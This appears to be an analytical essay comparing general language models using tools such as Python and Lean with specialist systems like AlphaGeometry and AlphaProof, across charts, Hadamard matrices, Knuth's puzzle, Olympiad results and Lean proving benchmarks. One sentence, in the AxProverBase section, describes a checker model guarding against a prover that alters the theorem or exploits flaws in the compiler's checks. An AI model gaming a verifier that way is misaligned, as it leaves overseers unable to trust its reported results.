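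Chartography tests whether models can read values from specialized charts, such as contour maps and wind diagrams. An answer is correct only if it falls within a range that experts set for that chart. Anthropic gave its models the image file, standard software libraries and a tool for cropping images. As the models' unaided scores improved, the gain from tools fell from 53 points to 44. But the tools removed about the same share of failures, roughly three quarters, for all three models.

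The tools are losing value in short-answer mathematics, where models can increasingly solve problems by reasoning that once needed a program. By the fourth test set out earlier, this is modest evidence for the general-agent picture. The tools have kept most of their value for reading charts, probably because a program can measure and enlarge an image much more precisely than the model can see it. Few popular benchmarks include problems that need billions of steps. A better model may find shortcuts for more of these problems, but where no shortcut exists, it will need the interpreter as much as before.

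### Gary Marcus's argument

In *How o3 and Grok 4 Accidentally Vindicated Neurosymbolic AI* (July 2025), the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus argued that scores like these support neurosymbolic AI, which combines neural networks with programs that work on explicit symbols and rules. Marcus had defended this approach for decades against researchers who expected larger networks and more data to be enough. Python is symbolic in this sense because a variable holds an exact value and a loop follows the same rule on every pass. If the leading models do better with Python than without it, Marcus argued, then their developers have adopted the approach that much of the field dismissed.

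He already held this position in 2018, when he wrote that deep learning should be one tool among many and that there was no need to abandon it. In *The Future Is Neuro-Symbolic*, Belle and Marcus make a scholarly version of the case, arguing that larger models still have trouble with reliable symbolic reasoning.

In an online discussion titled *o3 and Grok 4 accidentally vindicate neurosymbolic AI*, a commenter joked that if a Python interpreter counts, the major AI companies have been "winning" since 2022. A definition of neurosymbolic AI that includes every chatbot with Python covers systems that hardly anyone opposed.

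A more substantial reply draws on the computer scientist Richard Sutton's "bitter lesson", his 2019 argument that general methods that exploit more computing power eventually beat methods that rely on knowledge people build in. Sutton told a reporter for an article carried by Scientific American that the lesson still holds and that adding a "symbolic, more manually crafted element is probably a mistake." But a code interpreter isn't crafted for geometry or school word problems. It gives the model a great deal of exact computation and lets the model decide what to compute. Its success therefore fits Sutton's lesson at least as well as it fits Marcus's argument.

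The two sides differ most clearly over who has to write the rules. In LLM+P, people wrote the domain file, and a planner did the search. In PAL, Codex wrote every program. More recently, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* described a model that wrote down the mechanics of unfamiliar games as logical rules and invented a shorthand for tracking the state of play. Marcus has a good case that explicit rules are useful, but the evidence that people need to build them in is much weaker, because a neural network can now write many of them as needed.

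The sides in this dispute also don't match those in the dispute between the services picture and the general-agent picture. A single agent that writes and runs its own symbolic programs is neurosymbolic, but the general-agent picture also predicts such an agent.

### Models that write their own search programs

An interpreter reveals the most about a model when no existing program solves the problem. The Hadamard matrices announced in August 2026 look like an ideal case. A Hadamard matrix is a square grid of +1s and −1s in which any two rows agree in exactly half their positions. Mathematicians conjecture that one exists for every size divisible by 4, but for about twenty years nobody had found one of size 668. Epoch AI added that size to a list of open problems for AI in February 2026. On August 12, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic and two colleagues, with help from Claude, announced matrices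 for 668 and the eleven other missing sizes below 2,000.

Anyone can check these matrices with a few lines of code, but the announcement didn't explain how the search worked. In *New Hadamard matrices*, the blogger Nechita (2026) was delighted by the result but thought this omission was the one convincing complaint about it. He guessed that the search took some new ideas, a strong model, a lot of computing and a harness that kept improving near misses.

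In *Recent progress in the construction of Hadamard matrices*, Egan, Kotsireas and colleagues (2026) worked backwards from the finished matrices and found that four shorter sequences of signs determine most of each one. For size 668, the sequences contain 664 signs, which allow about 10^200 combinations. A program that tried them all would be very short, but it would never finish. For size 1,948, the sequences follow a repeating pattern that cuts the number of free choices from 1,948 to 220. Their analysis also suggests that for this size and four others, the search considered only sequences with an unusually even mix of frequencies. Choosing such restrictions is the specialist part of the work, and we can't tell from the matrices whether Claude or its human partners chose them.

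It is clearer who wrote the search programs in Egan and colleagues' own project. The team constructed matrices for sixteen further sizes, though others had posted some of these first. Claude Opus 5.5 wrote the Python and C++ programs behind twelve of the sixteen. The mathematicians still supplied much of the theory, including a 1972 theorem for combining smaller matrices into larger ones.

*Claude's Cycles* (Knuth, 2026) is the best record of a model developing its own search. Donald Knuth, who wrote *The Art of Computer Programming*, had spent several weeks on a puzzle about a three-dimensional grid with *m* points along each side. From every point, you can step forward in any of three directions, and a step off one side of the grid returns on the opposite side. The task is to divide all the possible steps among three round trips, each visiting every point exactly once. Knuth had a solution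 for *m* = 3, and his friend Filip Stappers had found solutions by computer for every *m* from 4 to 16. They wanted a rule that works for every size.

Stappers gave the problem to Claude Opus 4.6, which tried 31 approaches in about an hour:

1. It tested simple formulas, which failed, and then a brute-force search for *m* = 3. With 6 choices at each of 27 points, there were about 10^21 possibilities, and Claude gave up on the search as too slow.
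2. At the fifteenth attempt, it sorted the points into layers according to the sum of their coordinates, so that every step leads from one layer to the next.
3. At the eighteenth, it wrote a search program based on these layers, which found a solution for *m* = 3 in a tenth of a second after examining 10,932 partial solutions.
4. It found more solutions with simulated annealing, a method that makes random changes and gradually becomes less willing to accept bad ones. After the twenty-fifth attempt, it concluded that searching would never produce a general rule.
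5. At the thirtieth, it went back to an earlier solution and noticed that the choice in each layer depended on only one coordinate. The next program turned this pattern into a rule that worked for *m* = 3, 5, 7, 9 and 11.

Stappers checked the rule for every odd *m* up to 101, and Knuth wrote the proof. The same interpreter ran the brute-force search and the later successful one, so the success came from Claude's changes to the program. Claude probably couldn't have found the rule without an interpreter, since it studied solutions its programs had produced, but the interpreter contributed nothing specific to the puzzle.

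Claude had help from Stappers, who restarted it after errors and repeatedly reminded it to record its progress. Claude got stuck on even values of *m*, and eventually could no longer write and run its test programs properly. In a later session of about four hours, it spent much of the time speeding up its searches. It made better progress after Stappers suggested CP-SAT, a constraint solver from Google, which found solutions within seconds.

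On the even case, an established specialist tool beat the search programs that the general model had written, and a person had to suggest using the tool. This slightly supports the services picture on two of the four tests, the specialists' lead and who fits the parts together. But general models soon got past this limit. Within days, GPT-5.3-Codex had generated a program that worked for every even *m* tested from 8 to 200, and GPT-5.4 Pro had written a proof that the program works for all larger even values too.

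The finished programs run without a language model. Knuth's version of Claude's rule is about twenty lines of C that produce the three round trips for any odd *m* and do nothing else. New specialists arise in a similar way in Drexler's 2019 design, but here the broad service was a general model with an interpreter, and it developed the specialist in about an hour.

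## What happens when a specialist program is in charge and the language model assists?

When Claude worked on Knuth's puzzle, it chose the methods and used the interpreter to carry them out. In Google DeepMind's AlphaGeometry, by contrast, a conventional program does as much of the proof as it can, and a language model helps only when that program gets stuck. The company's AlphaProof and AlphaEvolve also put a search program in charge. The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), a yearly contest for high-school students, has since provided a rough way to compare such systems with language models that work alone.

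### How AlphaGeometry finds a proof

AlphaGeometry, described in *Solving olympiad geometry without human demonstrations* (Trinh, Wu and colleagues, 2024), proves theorems about points, lines and circles. It has two parts that take turns. One, the symbolic engine, starts from the facts stated in a problem and applies fixed rules of geometry until it reaches the conclusion or runs out of new facts. It also does algebra with angles, ratios and distances. For example, from *a* − *b* = *b* − *c* and *d* − *c* = *a* − *d*, it works out that *b* = *d*, because both equal half of *a* + *c*. This usually takes a few seconds.

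Many proofs need a point that the problem doesn't mention. In Trinh and colleagues' illustration, the goal is to prove that the angles at B and C are equal in a triangle ABC where AB = AC. The engine gets stuck, and the language model writes one line that adds D as the midpoint of BC. The engine then deduces that BD = DC. Triangles ABD and ACD now have three pairs of equal sides, so their angles match and the proof is complete. On harder problems, the engine and the model may go through up to 16 rounds, keeping as many as 512 alternative constructions under consideration.

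The language model learned from computer-generated proofs, without any human ones. Trinh and colleagues generated starting facts for nearly a billion random diagrams and had the engine deduce whatever followed from them. For each conclusion, a program traced which points the proof used. Any point that the proof needed but the theorem's statement didn't became an example of a helpful extra point. This produced 100 million different theorems with proofs, about 9 million of which included extra points. The engine therefore supplied the language model's training data as well as working with it, much as Stockfish supplied the evaluations that the chess networks learned from.

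### Who solved the 25 problems?

Trinh and colleagues tested AlphaGeometry on 30 geometry problems from past Olympiads. It solved 25, close to the 25.9 that an average gold medallist would have solved. The engine alone solved 14, so removing the language model loses 11 problems. Removing the engine would presumably lose all 25, because the language model only suggested points. The two losses add up to 36, more than the 25 solved, because some problems are again counted twice.

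If the language model alone would have solved no problems, the Shapley values are (14 + 25)/2 = 19.5 problems for the engine and (0 + 11)/2 = 5.5 for the language model. Zero may be a little too low, since the model trained on whole proofs. Each problem the model could have solved alone would move half a problem's credit to it from the engine.

In either case, the division is weak evidence about general models, because both parts were specialists. The language model had 151 million parameters and a vocabulary of 757 tokens, and it was trained only on synthetic geometry. When Trinh and colleagues replaced it with GPT-4, the strongest general model they tested, the system solved 15 problems, one more than the engine alone. GPT-4 without the engine solved none. AlphaGeometry was therefore a good example for the services picture in early 2024, because its two narrow components together did something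 that a much larger general model could not.

But the pair had a very small range. Its formal language could express only 75% of Olympiad geometry problems, leaving out types such as inequalities. People translated the problems by hand. Trinh and colleagues hoped to use the same method in other parts of mathematics, but for each one somebody would have to write a language for its objects, a generator of random problems, an engine, and a way to trace the engine's steps.

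### Wu's method

AlphaGeometry's language model looked essential partly because the older methods in the comparison did badly. One was Wu's method, which the mathematician Wu Wenjun published in the 1970s. It turns a geometry problem into polynomial equations and checks whether the conclusion follows from them.

A simple case is the theorem that an angle in a semicircle is a right angle. Put a circle of radius 1 around the origin, with a diameter from A at (−1, 0) to B at (1, 0), and let C be any other point (*x*, *y*) on the circle. The hypothesis is

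*x*² + *y*² − 1 = 0

The lines CA and CB are perpendicular if

(*x* + 1)(*x* − 1) + *y*² = 0

Multiplying out the brackets gives the same equation as the hypothesis, so the theorem is true. In harder problems, Wu's method removes one unknown at a time by dividing polynomials. If the final remainder is zero, the theorem holds, except perhaps in degenerate cases, such as a triangle whose corners all lie on one line.

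Trinh and colleagues reported that Wu's method solved 10 of the 30 problems when given 48 hours for each. Sinha, Prabhu and colleagues (2024), in *Wu's Method can Boost Symbolic AI to Rival Silver Medalists*, reran the method in JGEX, an existing geometry program, and solved 15 on a laptop, 14 of them in less than five seconds each. They couldn't enter four of the 30 problems because JGEX lacked the necessary constructions.

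Wu's method and AlphaGeometry's engine together solved 21 problems without a language model, just short of the average silver medallist's 22.9. Adding Wu's method to the full AlphaGeometry raised the total from 25 to 27. Wu's method solved 15 problems by itself but added only two here, because AlphaGeometry could already solve the other 13.

Suppose Wu's method is counted as a third part and can't use the language model's suggestions. Averaged over the six possible orders, the engine then gets about 13.8 of the 27 problems, Wu's method 9.3 and the language model 3.8. The language model's share drops from 22% to 14%, although it still suggests exactly the same points, because Wu's method can solve some of the problems for which the engine had needed help.

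### Random points

In *Gold-Medal-Level Olympiad Geometry Solving with Efficient Heuristic Auxiliary Constructions* (2025), Duan, Liang and colleagues tested whether a language model was needed to choose the points. They built an engine similar to AlphaGeometry's but about 20 times faster, and had a program add points at random whenever the engine got stuck. The table combines their results with those of Trinh and colleagues.

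| Engine | Source of extra points | Solved out of 30 |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaGeometry's | None | 14 |
| AlphaGeometry's | GPT-4 | 15 |
| AlphaGeometry's | Rules written by people | 18 |
| AlphaGeometry's | Its own language model | 25 |
| Duan and colleagues' | None | 15 |
| Duan and colleagues' | Random choice | 25 |
| Duan and colleagues' | HAGeo | 28 |

HAGeo is their more selective method. It draws the diagram with exact coordinates and looks for coincidences, such as three lines that meet at one point or a midpoint that lies on a circle. It then adds up to six of those points, chosen at random, and runs the engine again. The system has no neural network and made up to 4,096 attempts per problem on this test.

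Duan and colleagues also found a mistake in one of AlphaGeometry's 25 published proofs. One step relied on three points lying on a line, which was never proved. They therefore credit AlphaGeometry with solving 24 problems, one fewer than random choice solved.

AlphaGeometry's language model may still have been better than chance. AlphaGeometry's engine was slower, so it could test fewer suggestions in the same time, and the two engines followed somewhat different rules. A fairer replacement test would connect AlphaGeometry's language model to the faster engine. But the result shows that the 11 problems in the removal test were a poor measure of the model's insight, because some of that gain came from having extra points to try, however they were chosen.

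Random guessing works here because the engine can check each guess quickly. If one guess in a thousand leads to a proof, 4,096 independent guesses have a 98% chance of including one that works. If only one in 100,000 does, the chance is 4%. Choosing well should therefore matter more on harder problems, and results from Duan and colleagues' larger set of 409 problems support this. With 2,048 attempts, random choice solved 62 of the 112 problems at the second of five difficulty levels, and HAGeo solved 87. At the next level, random choice solved 13 of 71 and HAGeo solved 29. AlphaGeometry solved 44 and 13 at those levels, although Duan and colleagues had to shrink its search to fit on their computer.

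### AlphaGeometry 2

Google DeepMind improved nearly every part of AlphaGeometry at once. *Gold-medalist Performance in Solving Olympiad Geometry with AlphaGeometry2* (Chervonyi, Trinh and colleagues, 2025) describes a formal language that covers 88% of the Olympiad geometry problems set from 2000 to 2024, and an engine that runs about 300 times faster. The team also replaced the small language model with several larger ones based on Gemini, Google's family of general models. The new system solved 42 of 50 problems, compared with 27 for the original system and 16 for the new engine alone.

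With the same assumption as before, the Shapley values are 29 problems for the engine and 13 for the language models, whose share rises from 22% to 31%. The training experiments suggest that Gemini's general knowledge does not explain this rise. Chervonyi and colleagues trained some models from scratch on geometry, and others from versions of Gemini that had already learned mathematics in ordinary language. The two kinds did about equally well. They had slightly different skills, so using both helped, but broad knowledge gave no clear advantage in choosing points.

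Much of the credit given to the language models also belongs to the search around them. Twenty-six of the solved problems needed extra points. The system solved two of these when the model gave only its most likely answer, and nine when it gave 32 varied answers. It solved all 26 only with the full search, in which several differently designed searches ran in parallel and shared the facts they had proved.

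Gemini was more useful at the start of the process, for translating problems into formal language. After seeing a few dozen examples, it correctly formalized 33 of the 44 Olympiad problems that the new language could express. Translation requires some understanding of ordinary language, which a model trained only on synthetic geometry doesn't have.

### AlphaEvolve

Random suggestions would be much less useful in AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind introduced in May 2025. AlphaEvolve improves computer programs, and a random change to a program usually breaks it.

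A person gives AlphaEvolve a starting program and a second program that scores the results. AlphaEvolve picks a promising program from its collection and prompts a Gemini model to edit it, with some earlier attempts included in the prompt. It then runs the edited program, records the score, and adds the best programs to the collection. AlphaEvolve used this process to find a method for multiplying two 4×4 grids of complex numbers with 48 multiplications. The previous record of 49 came from applying Volker Strassen's 1969 method twice.

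Google DeepMind tested AlphaEvolve with parts removed or changed, both on this problem and on one about packing spheres. The system did worse when every edit started from the original program, when the prompts left out background information, and when a small language model made all the edits. So both the search and the strength of the general model mattered. The same Gemini models could suggest edits for very different problems, as long as a person wrote a new scoring program for each. This makes AlphaEvolve better evidence of what a general model can contribute than AlphaGeometry is, even though a search program runs both.

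### AlphaProof

AlphaProof works in the proof assistant Lean, so it can attempt problems in most areas of mathematics. In *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning*, Hubert, Mehta and colleagues (2025) treat proving a theorem as a game. The position is the list of facts established so far and goals still to prove. A move is a "tactic", a short command that changes this list. AlphaProof loses one point for every move, so the best way to play is to find a short proof.

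Suppose we want to prove there is a prime larger than *n*. A good move is to define *p* as the smallest prime factor of *n*! + 1. Dividing *n*! + 1 by any number from 2 to *n* leaves a remainder of 1, so *p* must be larger than *n*. Like the midpoint in AlphaGeometry's triangle, *p* isn't in the problem, and the proof is easy once somebody thinks of *p*.

In AlphaProof, a neural network with 3 billion parameters suggests moves and estimates how many more the proof will need. A tree search, adapted from Google DeepMind's game-playing program AlphaZero, uses these estimates to decide which lines to explore. Lean rejects any illegal move. The system learns by reinforcement. It attempts many problems, and its developers train the network on the attempts that succeed.

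A Go program can play against itself from the same empty board millions of times, but a prover needs a supply of different problems. People had written far too few in Lean. Hubert and colleagues therefore built a translator from Gemini 1.5 Pro:

1. Experts translated about 2,500 problems into Lean by hand, and wrote out their reasoning for about 50 of them. Gemini used these to write explanations for the rest.
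2. The translator practised on problems that already had a correct Lean version. AlphaProof checked its work by trying to prove that the new version and the correct one were equivalent. Successful translations became new training examples, of which there were eventually about 70,000.
3. The translator turned roughly a million ordinary problems into about 80 million Lean statements, usually producing many versions of each problem.

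Many of these translations were wrong. Shortly before the 2024 Olympiad, the translator correctly translated 60% of a sample of Olympiad problems on its first try. But AlphaProof could still learn from a wrong translation. If the translator turned "the sum of two odd numbers is even" into "the sum of two odd numbers is odd", AlphaProof could practice disproving it. During training, AlphaProof was randomly assigned to prove or disprove each statement.

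The translation used about 100,000 TPU-days, where a TPU-day is one day on one of Google's AI chips, and the reinforcement learning used about 80,000. So more than half of this computing went to the work of a general model, Gemini, although it played no part in the tree search. Once trained, AlphaProof could find the same proofs without Gemini, but without Gemini's translations it would have had only a few thousand hand-translated problems to train on.

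On the hardest problems, AlphaProof also trained while working on them. Gemini wrote hundreds of thousands of variations on the problem, such as simpler cases and possible intermediate steps, and AlphaProof trained on these until it could prove the original. On a set of 258 past Olympiad problems, ordinary search solved 43.7% with 12 hours of chip time per problem. Adding this training raised the figure to 58.3% but took about 500 days of chip time per problem.

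### The 2024 Olympiad

The IMO has six problems, worth seven points each. In 2024, AlphaProof solved three and AlphaGeometry 2 solved the geometry problem, for a total of 28 out of 42, a silver-medal score one point below gold. The problems AlphaProof solved included the hardest one, which only five human contestants solved.

The credit is easy to divide between the two systems because they worked on different problems. The score would have been 21 points lower without AlphaProof and seven points lower without AlphaGeometry 2, and, unusually, these losses add up to the total score.

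That division leaves out two other contributors. The first was a group of human experts who translated the five non-geometry problems into Lean by hand as soon as the organizers released them. One problem was so awkward that they failed to translate it on the first day. But Hubert and colleagues also ran their automatic translator as a side experiment, and it correctly translated the three problems that AlphaProof went on to solve, so the experts may have added little to the final score.

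The other contributor, Gemini 1.5 Pro, suggested candidate answers. All three of AlphaProof's problems asked contestants to find an answer and then prove it, and Lean can't check a proof until the answer is filled in. Gemini, with access to Python, suggested 500 candidates for each problem, and the right answer was always among them. AlphaProof quickly disproved 99% of the wrong candidates for one problem and 98% for another, but only 7% for the hardest.

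Removing Gemini's guesses without replacing them would have lost the same 21 points as removing AlphaProof. But the answers were much easier to find than the proofs. For example, a person or a short program could have guessed the answer to Problem 2, the pair (1, 1), from small cases. Gemini probably added little on the day beyond what a simple guessing program would have.

### From silver to full marks

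The contests that followed resemble a removal test that nobody planned.

| Year | System | Method | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 | Lean and a geometry engine | 28 points |
| 2025 | Gemini Deep Think | General model, ordinary language | 35 points |
| 2025 | OpenAI's experimental model | General model, ordinary language | 35 points |
| 2025 | ByteDance's Seed-Prover | Lean and a geometry engine | 30 points by the deadline, five full solutions later |
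| 2025 | Harmonic's Aristotle | Lean and a geometry engine | Five full solutions |
| 2026 | RedNote's dots-note-3.0 | Language model | 42 points |

The 2025 general models read the problems and wrote their proofs in English. *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (2026) describes both as working in natural language throughout and reports that they earned full marks on each of the five problems they solved. OpenAI said its model had no tools or internet access. Both models worked within the contestants' time limit of two four-and-a-half-hour sessions, whereas AlphaProof had taken two to three days for each of its solutions.

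The change was especially abrupt in geometry. In February 2025, Chervonyi and colleagues reported that OpenAI's o1 and a reasoning version of Gemini solved none of their 50 test problems. In July, newer models from Google and OpenAI both solved that year's Olympiad geometry problem without a geometry engine.

In July 2026, RedNote, the Chinese social media company also known as Xiaohongshu, announced that its AI model had achieved a perfect score at the maths Olympiad. Chen (2026) reports in *RedNote’s AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad* that no AI model had done this before. Huawei announced full marks for its system Celia in the same week. Seven of the 666 human contestants also got full marks, according to InternetUA's *Наздогнав людей. Штучний інтелект вперше набрав 100% балів на найвідомішому математичному конкурсі* (2026). The same article describes a test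 in which the investor Deedy Das gave the problems to systems from OpenAI, Anthropic, Moonshot AI and Axiom Math, and all four scored the full 42 points.

InternetUA doesn't report whether the 2026 systems could run code, so the 2025 results are better evidence of what a model can do without tools. The 2026 results also include specialists, since Axiom Math is best known for a system that writes proofs in Lean. When both kinds of system get full marks, the contest can no longer show which is stronger.

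The results show that by 2025 a system could reach gold without a proof assistant or a geometry engine, and that the hybrids which still used them did no better. None of the four systems in the table for that year solved Problem 6. AlphaProof would have had nothing to search without Lean, but the results don't measure how much Lean contributed to its silver medal, because the problems, models, developers and budgets all changed from year to year.

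This is stronger evidence for the general-agent picture than the results in chess or planning, because finding proofs depends more on judgement and the specialists' lead disappeared within a year. But the evidence comes from only one contest, whose problems have short solutions and use a fairly small stock of ideas.

Formalization probably explains part of the change. AlphaProof was weakest in combinatorics, the mathematics of counting and arranging things. It solved neither of the two combinatorics problems in 2024, and even with extra practice it solved only 20% of those from past Olympiads. These problems are often easy to describe in words but hard to write in Lean. The translator successfully translated only a third of them, compared with 81% in algebra. A model that works in English avoids this obstacle, as long as somebody can check the result.

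That condition matters more outside contests. At the Olympiad, experienced graders read every proof, but a company or a mathematician may have thousands of proofs and few people to read them. Lean can check those proofs without help by running every step through a small, heavily tested core program, although someone still has to make sure that the formal statement means what it should. Not all specialist software offers the same protection, and AlphaGeometry's flawed proof came from its symbolic engine.

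### Did the specialists train their successors?

General models may have learned to write proofs partly from data that specialist systems produced. When Google DeepMind announced its 2025 gold medal, it said it had trained Gemini Deep Think on theorem-proving data and given it a collection of good solutions. If that material included proofs that AlphaProof or AlphaGeometry had found, those systems contributed to the medal even though neither ran during the contest.

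The difference in format is a weaker defence than it might seem. AlphaProof's proofs are lists of Lean commands, which look nothing like an Olympiad solution in English. But Chervonyi and colleagues got similar results whether they trained their models on geometry in its formal language or ordinary language. A company could also have one of its models translate formal proofs into English before training on them.

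The number of successful companies is better evidence against the objection. OpenAI got the same score in the same year without access to Google DeepMind's private collection of proofs. It could have produced its own collection, since anyone can use Lean to check proofs for free. But then the essential ingredients would be a proof checker and a lot of computing, rather than the particular specialists that had led the field. AlphaProof also could have supplied relatively few good proofs in combinatorics, its weakest subject, yet the 2026 systems solved every problem.

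Developers could measure how much the specialists' data helped by training the same general model twice, once with machine-checked proofs and once with an equal amount of other mathematics, and comparing the two on new problems. This would be expensive with the leading models, but smaller models with published training methods, such as the one in *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold*, would be a reasonable place to start.

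Even if the specialists' data turned out to be essential, that would only partly support Drexler's services picture. He expected some services to develop others, and a prover that generates training data for another system fits that description. But he also expected specialists to remain better at their own work. Once a general model has learned from a specialist and can match it, there is no reason to consult the specialist, at least for contest problems.

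General models and specialist systems have also contributed to each other's results. AlphaProof learned from 80 million statements that a version of Gemini had translated, and some of AlphaGeometry 2's language models began as versions of Gemini. If AlphaProof gets part of the credit for a general model's gold medal, then Gemini should get part of the credit for AlphaProof's silver.

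## Do general models with a proof checker beat models trained to prove theorems?

By October 2026, general models with access to Lean had caught up with trained provers on one major test of formal proof and come within two problems of first place on another. In January, the best of the trained provers were still well ahead. Both sides write in Lean on these tests and a program checks their proofs, so the comparison is cleaner than the one at the Olympiad, where the specialists wrote in Lean and the general models in English.

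Lean can check a model's finished proof, and it can also return errors while the model is still working. These two uses deserve separate credit, because a system can check its finished proofs with Lean without ever learning from the errors Lean returns.

### How a model works with Lean

Suppose a model has to prove that 0 + *n* = *n* for every natural number *n*. Lean defines addition by counting up the second number, so *n* + 0 = *n* is true by definition but 0 + *n* = *n* is not. If the model's first attempt is `rfl`, the command for "both sides are the same by definition", Lean returns an error. The model might then try induction and leave the harder case open with `sorry`, a placeholder for a missing proof:

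```
theorem zero_plus (n : Nat) : 0 + n = n := by
  induction n with
  | zero => rfl
  | succ n ih => sorry
```

Lean now accepts the first case and reports that the second still lacks a proof that 0 + (*n* + 1) = *n* + 1, given 0 + *n* = *n*. Lean accepts the full proof after the model replaces `sorry` with `rw [← Nat.add_assoc, ih]`, which regroups the left side as (0 + *n*) + 1 and then substitutes *n* for 0 + *n*.

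Feedback on which steps are wrong matters more as proofs get longer. Suppose a proof has 20 steps and the model gets each one right 80% of the time. Only about 1.2% of attempts (0.8^20) will get all 20 right, so five fresh attempts have a 6% chance of including a correct proof. If Lean instead marks the wrong steps after each attempt and the model rewrites only those, the chance that every step is right by the fifth attempt is (1 − 0.2^5)^20, or 99.4%. The real advantage is smaller, because correcting individual steps won't fix a proof with the wrong strategy.

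### Which part of the loop matters most?

Requena, Letson and colleagues (2026), in *A Minimal Agent for Automated Theorem Proving*, built a deliberately simple system, AxProverBase, to find out. A general model proposes a proof and Lean compiles it. If the proof compiles without gaps, a second language model checks that the first hasn't changed the theorem or exploited a flaw in the compiler's checks. Otherwise the feedback goes into a memory and the first model tries again, up to 50 times in the full system. The system uses no model trained specifically to prove theorems.

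The researchers added the parts one at a time, using Claude Opus 4.5 and 100 problems from PutnamBench. PutnamBench has 672 problems from the Putnam, a North American mathematics contest for undergraduates, written in Lean. Feedback on the previous attempt produced the largest gain, followed by memory. Memory worked best when the model kept its own notes. With notes, the system proved 7% more theorems than with a record of its last five attempts, and cost 20% less. Tools for searching the web and Mathlib, Lean's main library of definitions and theorems, helped least.

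This ranking depends partly on the order in which the components were added. Search came last, when the model could already learn from error messages that it had used the wrong name for a theorem. Search might have looked more valuable without memory, and calculating a Shapley value would require testing that combination too. The experiment also doesn't measure the value of having Lean check the final proof, since Lean did this in every configuration.

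Requena and colleagues then varied the model. Without feedback, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3 Pro each solved around 5% of the problems in 20 attempts. Inside the full system, the Claude models proved about three times as many theorems as the Gemini models, a difference that did not appear when the models were tested alone.

The researchers conclude that stronger models gain more from the same harness. That is probably true, but much of the gap between models came from outdated knowledge of Mathlib. The Gemini models repeatedly tried to load parts of the library that had moved or never existed. These mistakes made up 56% of Flash's errors and 33% of Pro's, compared with about 1% or less for the Claude models. Trained provers face the same risk, because Lean and Mathlib change often and a prover that learned an old version may need retraining.

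### The scores in January 2026

The final version of AxProverBase used Opus 4.5 with a larger allowance for reasoning. Requena and colleagues compared its results with those published for other systems, including some on FATE-H, a set of advanced algebra problems.

| System | Type | PutnamBench | FATE-H | Budget per problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Prover-V2 | Trained prover | 7.1% | 3.0% | 1,024 attempts (64 on FATE-H) |
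| Goedel-Prover-V2 | Trained prover | 13.0% | 2.0% | 184 attempts (64 on FATE-H) |
| AxProverBase | General model with Lean | 54.7% | 66.0% | One run of up to 50 revisions |
| Hilbert | General model and trained prover | 55.9% | – | One run |
| Hilbert | General model and trained prover | 70.0% | – | 1,840 attempts |
| Seed-Prover 1.5 | Trained prover | 87.9% | 80.0% | 10 days on one AI chip |

Hilbert is itself a hybrid. One model reasons in ordinary language and a specialist writes the Lean, and when a direct proof fails, the system breaks the problem into smaller goals and tries each of them. AxProverBase almost matched its single-run score with roughly a hundredth of the tokens. (Requena and colleagues also give a lower figure for Hilbert, 45.9%, in another part of their paper.)

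AxProverBase did far better than Goedel-Prover-V2, but the comparison overstates the advantage of general models. Goedel-Prover-V2 is an older and much smaller model, and the two systems used computing in different ways. AxProverBase could also search the web, where solutions to old Putnam problems are easy to find in English. The researchers allowed this because they regard writing Lean that compiles as the main obstacle, but web access makes the score a weaker measure of whether the model could find the mathematics itself.

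The best of the trained provers were still ahead. Seed-Prover 1.5, from ByteDance, beat AxProverBase by 33 points, but it used ten days of chip time per problem, a much larger budget than AxProverBase's 50 revisions. Prices allow a closer comparison. With a limit of $100 per problem, Aleph, a commercial prover, solved 500 of the 672 problems, or 74%, at an average cost of $23. AxProverBase averaged $12.60 per problem across all its benchmarks. The difference in cost is probably too small to explain Aleph's lead of nearly 20 points.

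LeanCat is a benchmark of theorems in category theory, a very abstract branch of mathematics. Opus 4.5 alone proved 12% of them with four attempts at each. AxProverBase, which runs almost the same model in a loop with Lean's feedback and a place to keep notes, proved 59% in one run. The feedback and notes therefore gave a general model much of the improvement that developers had previously sought by training specialist models.

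Other simple systems besides AxProverBase have also done well. G-Research's blog post *The Three Horsemen* (2025) describes agents with very little custom software. The best setup found 213 PutnamBench proofs, compared with the 86 found earlier by Goedel-Prover-V2.

### Twelve new Putnam problems

The problems in the December 2025 Putnam were too recent for existing models to have seen the solutions in training. In *Numina-Lean-Agent*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) gave the problems to Claude Code, Anthropic's general-purpose coding agent, running on Opus 4.5. The agent had a theorem search engine, tools for working with Lean and a way to ask other language models for advice, but it could not search the internet.

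They also gave it an "informal prover", which worked out solutions in English before Claude translated them into Lean. One copy of Gemini 3 Pro wrote a solution and another checked it three times. If any check failed, the first copy revised the solution, for up to 20 rounds.

| System | Solved out of 12 | Not solved |
|---|---|---|
| Numina-Lean-Agent without the informal prover | 4 | Eight problems |
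| Numina-Lean-Agent with the informal prover | 11 | A5 |
| Numina-Lean-Agent with the informal prover and a subagent | 12 | – |
| AxiomProver | 12 | – |
| Seed-Prover 1.5 | 11 | A5 |
| Aristotle | 10 | A5, B4 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, in Rocq | 10 | A5, B6 |

Without the informal prover, the system solved seven fewer problems, a loss of more than half its total. The informal prover is a second general model instructed to solve and check mathematics problems in English, not a specialist tool in the sense used here. The loss therefore measures what general reasoning added to a coding agent that already had Lean's feedback. It also includes the effect of extra computing, since the informal prover could call Gemini dozens of times.

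One small experiment suggests that the extra computing doesn't fully explain the results. Liu and colleagues compared two ways to use the same number of calls on problem B4. Revising a single solution led to a Lean proof after five rounds, while ten rounds of independent solutions did not. This is only one problem, but the result agrees with what Requena and colleagues found for revisions in Lean.

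The last problem, A5, needed help from the engineers. Claude kept getting stuck on one key lemma (an intermediate result). Liu and colleagues suspected that Claude's context had become too long, so they had a separate agent work on the lemma alone, with hints in English from GPT-5.2. This took 34 hours and a budget of about $1,000, compared with about $50 for most of the other problems. On the third of the four tests, which is about who fits the parts together, A5 counts against the general-agent picture, because people diagnosed the difficulty and changed the system.

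AxiomProver, built by the company Axiom Math, also solved all 12 problems. According to Axiom Math's *AxiomProver at Putnam 2025*, it had solved eight by the end of the competition and solved the other four over the following days. Numina-Lean-Agent was faster than AxiomProver on seven of the 12, although it worked in sequence, but it was slower overall because it spent 34 hours on problem A5.

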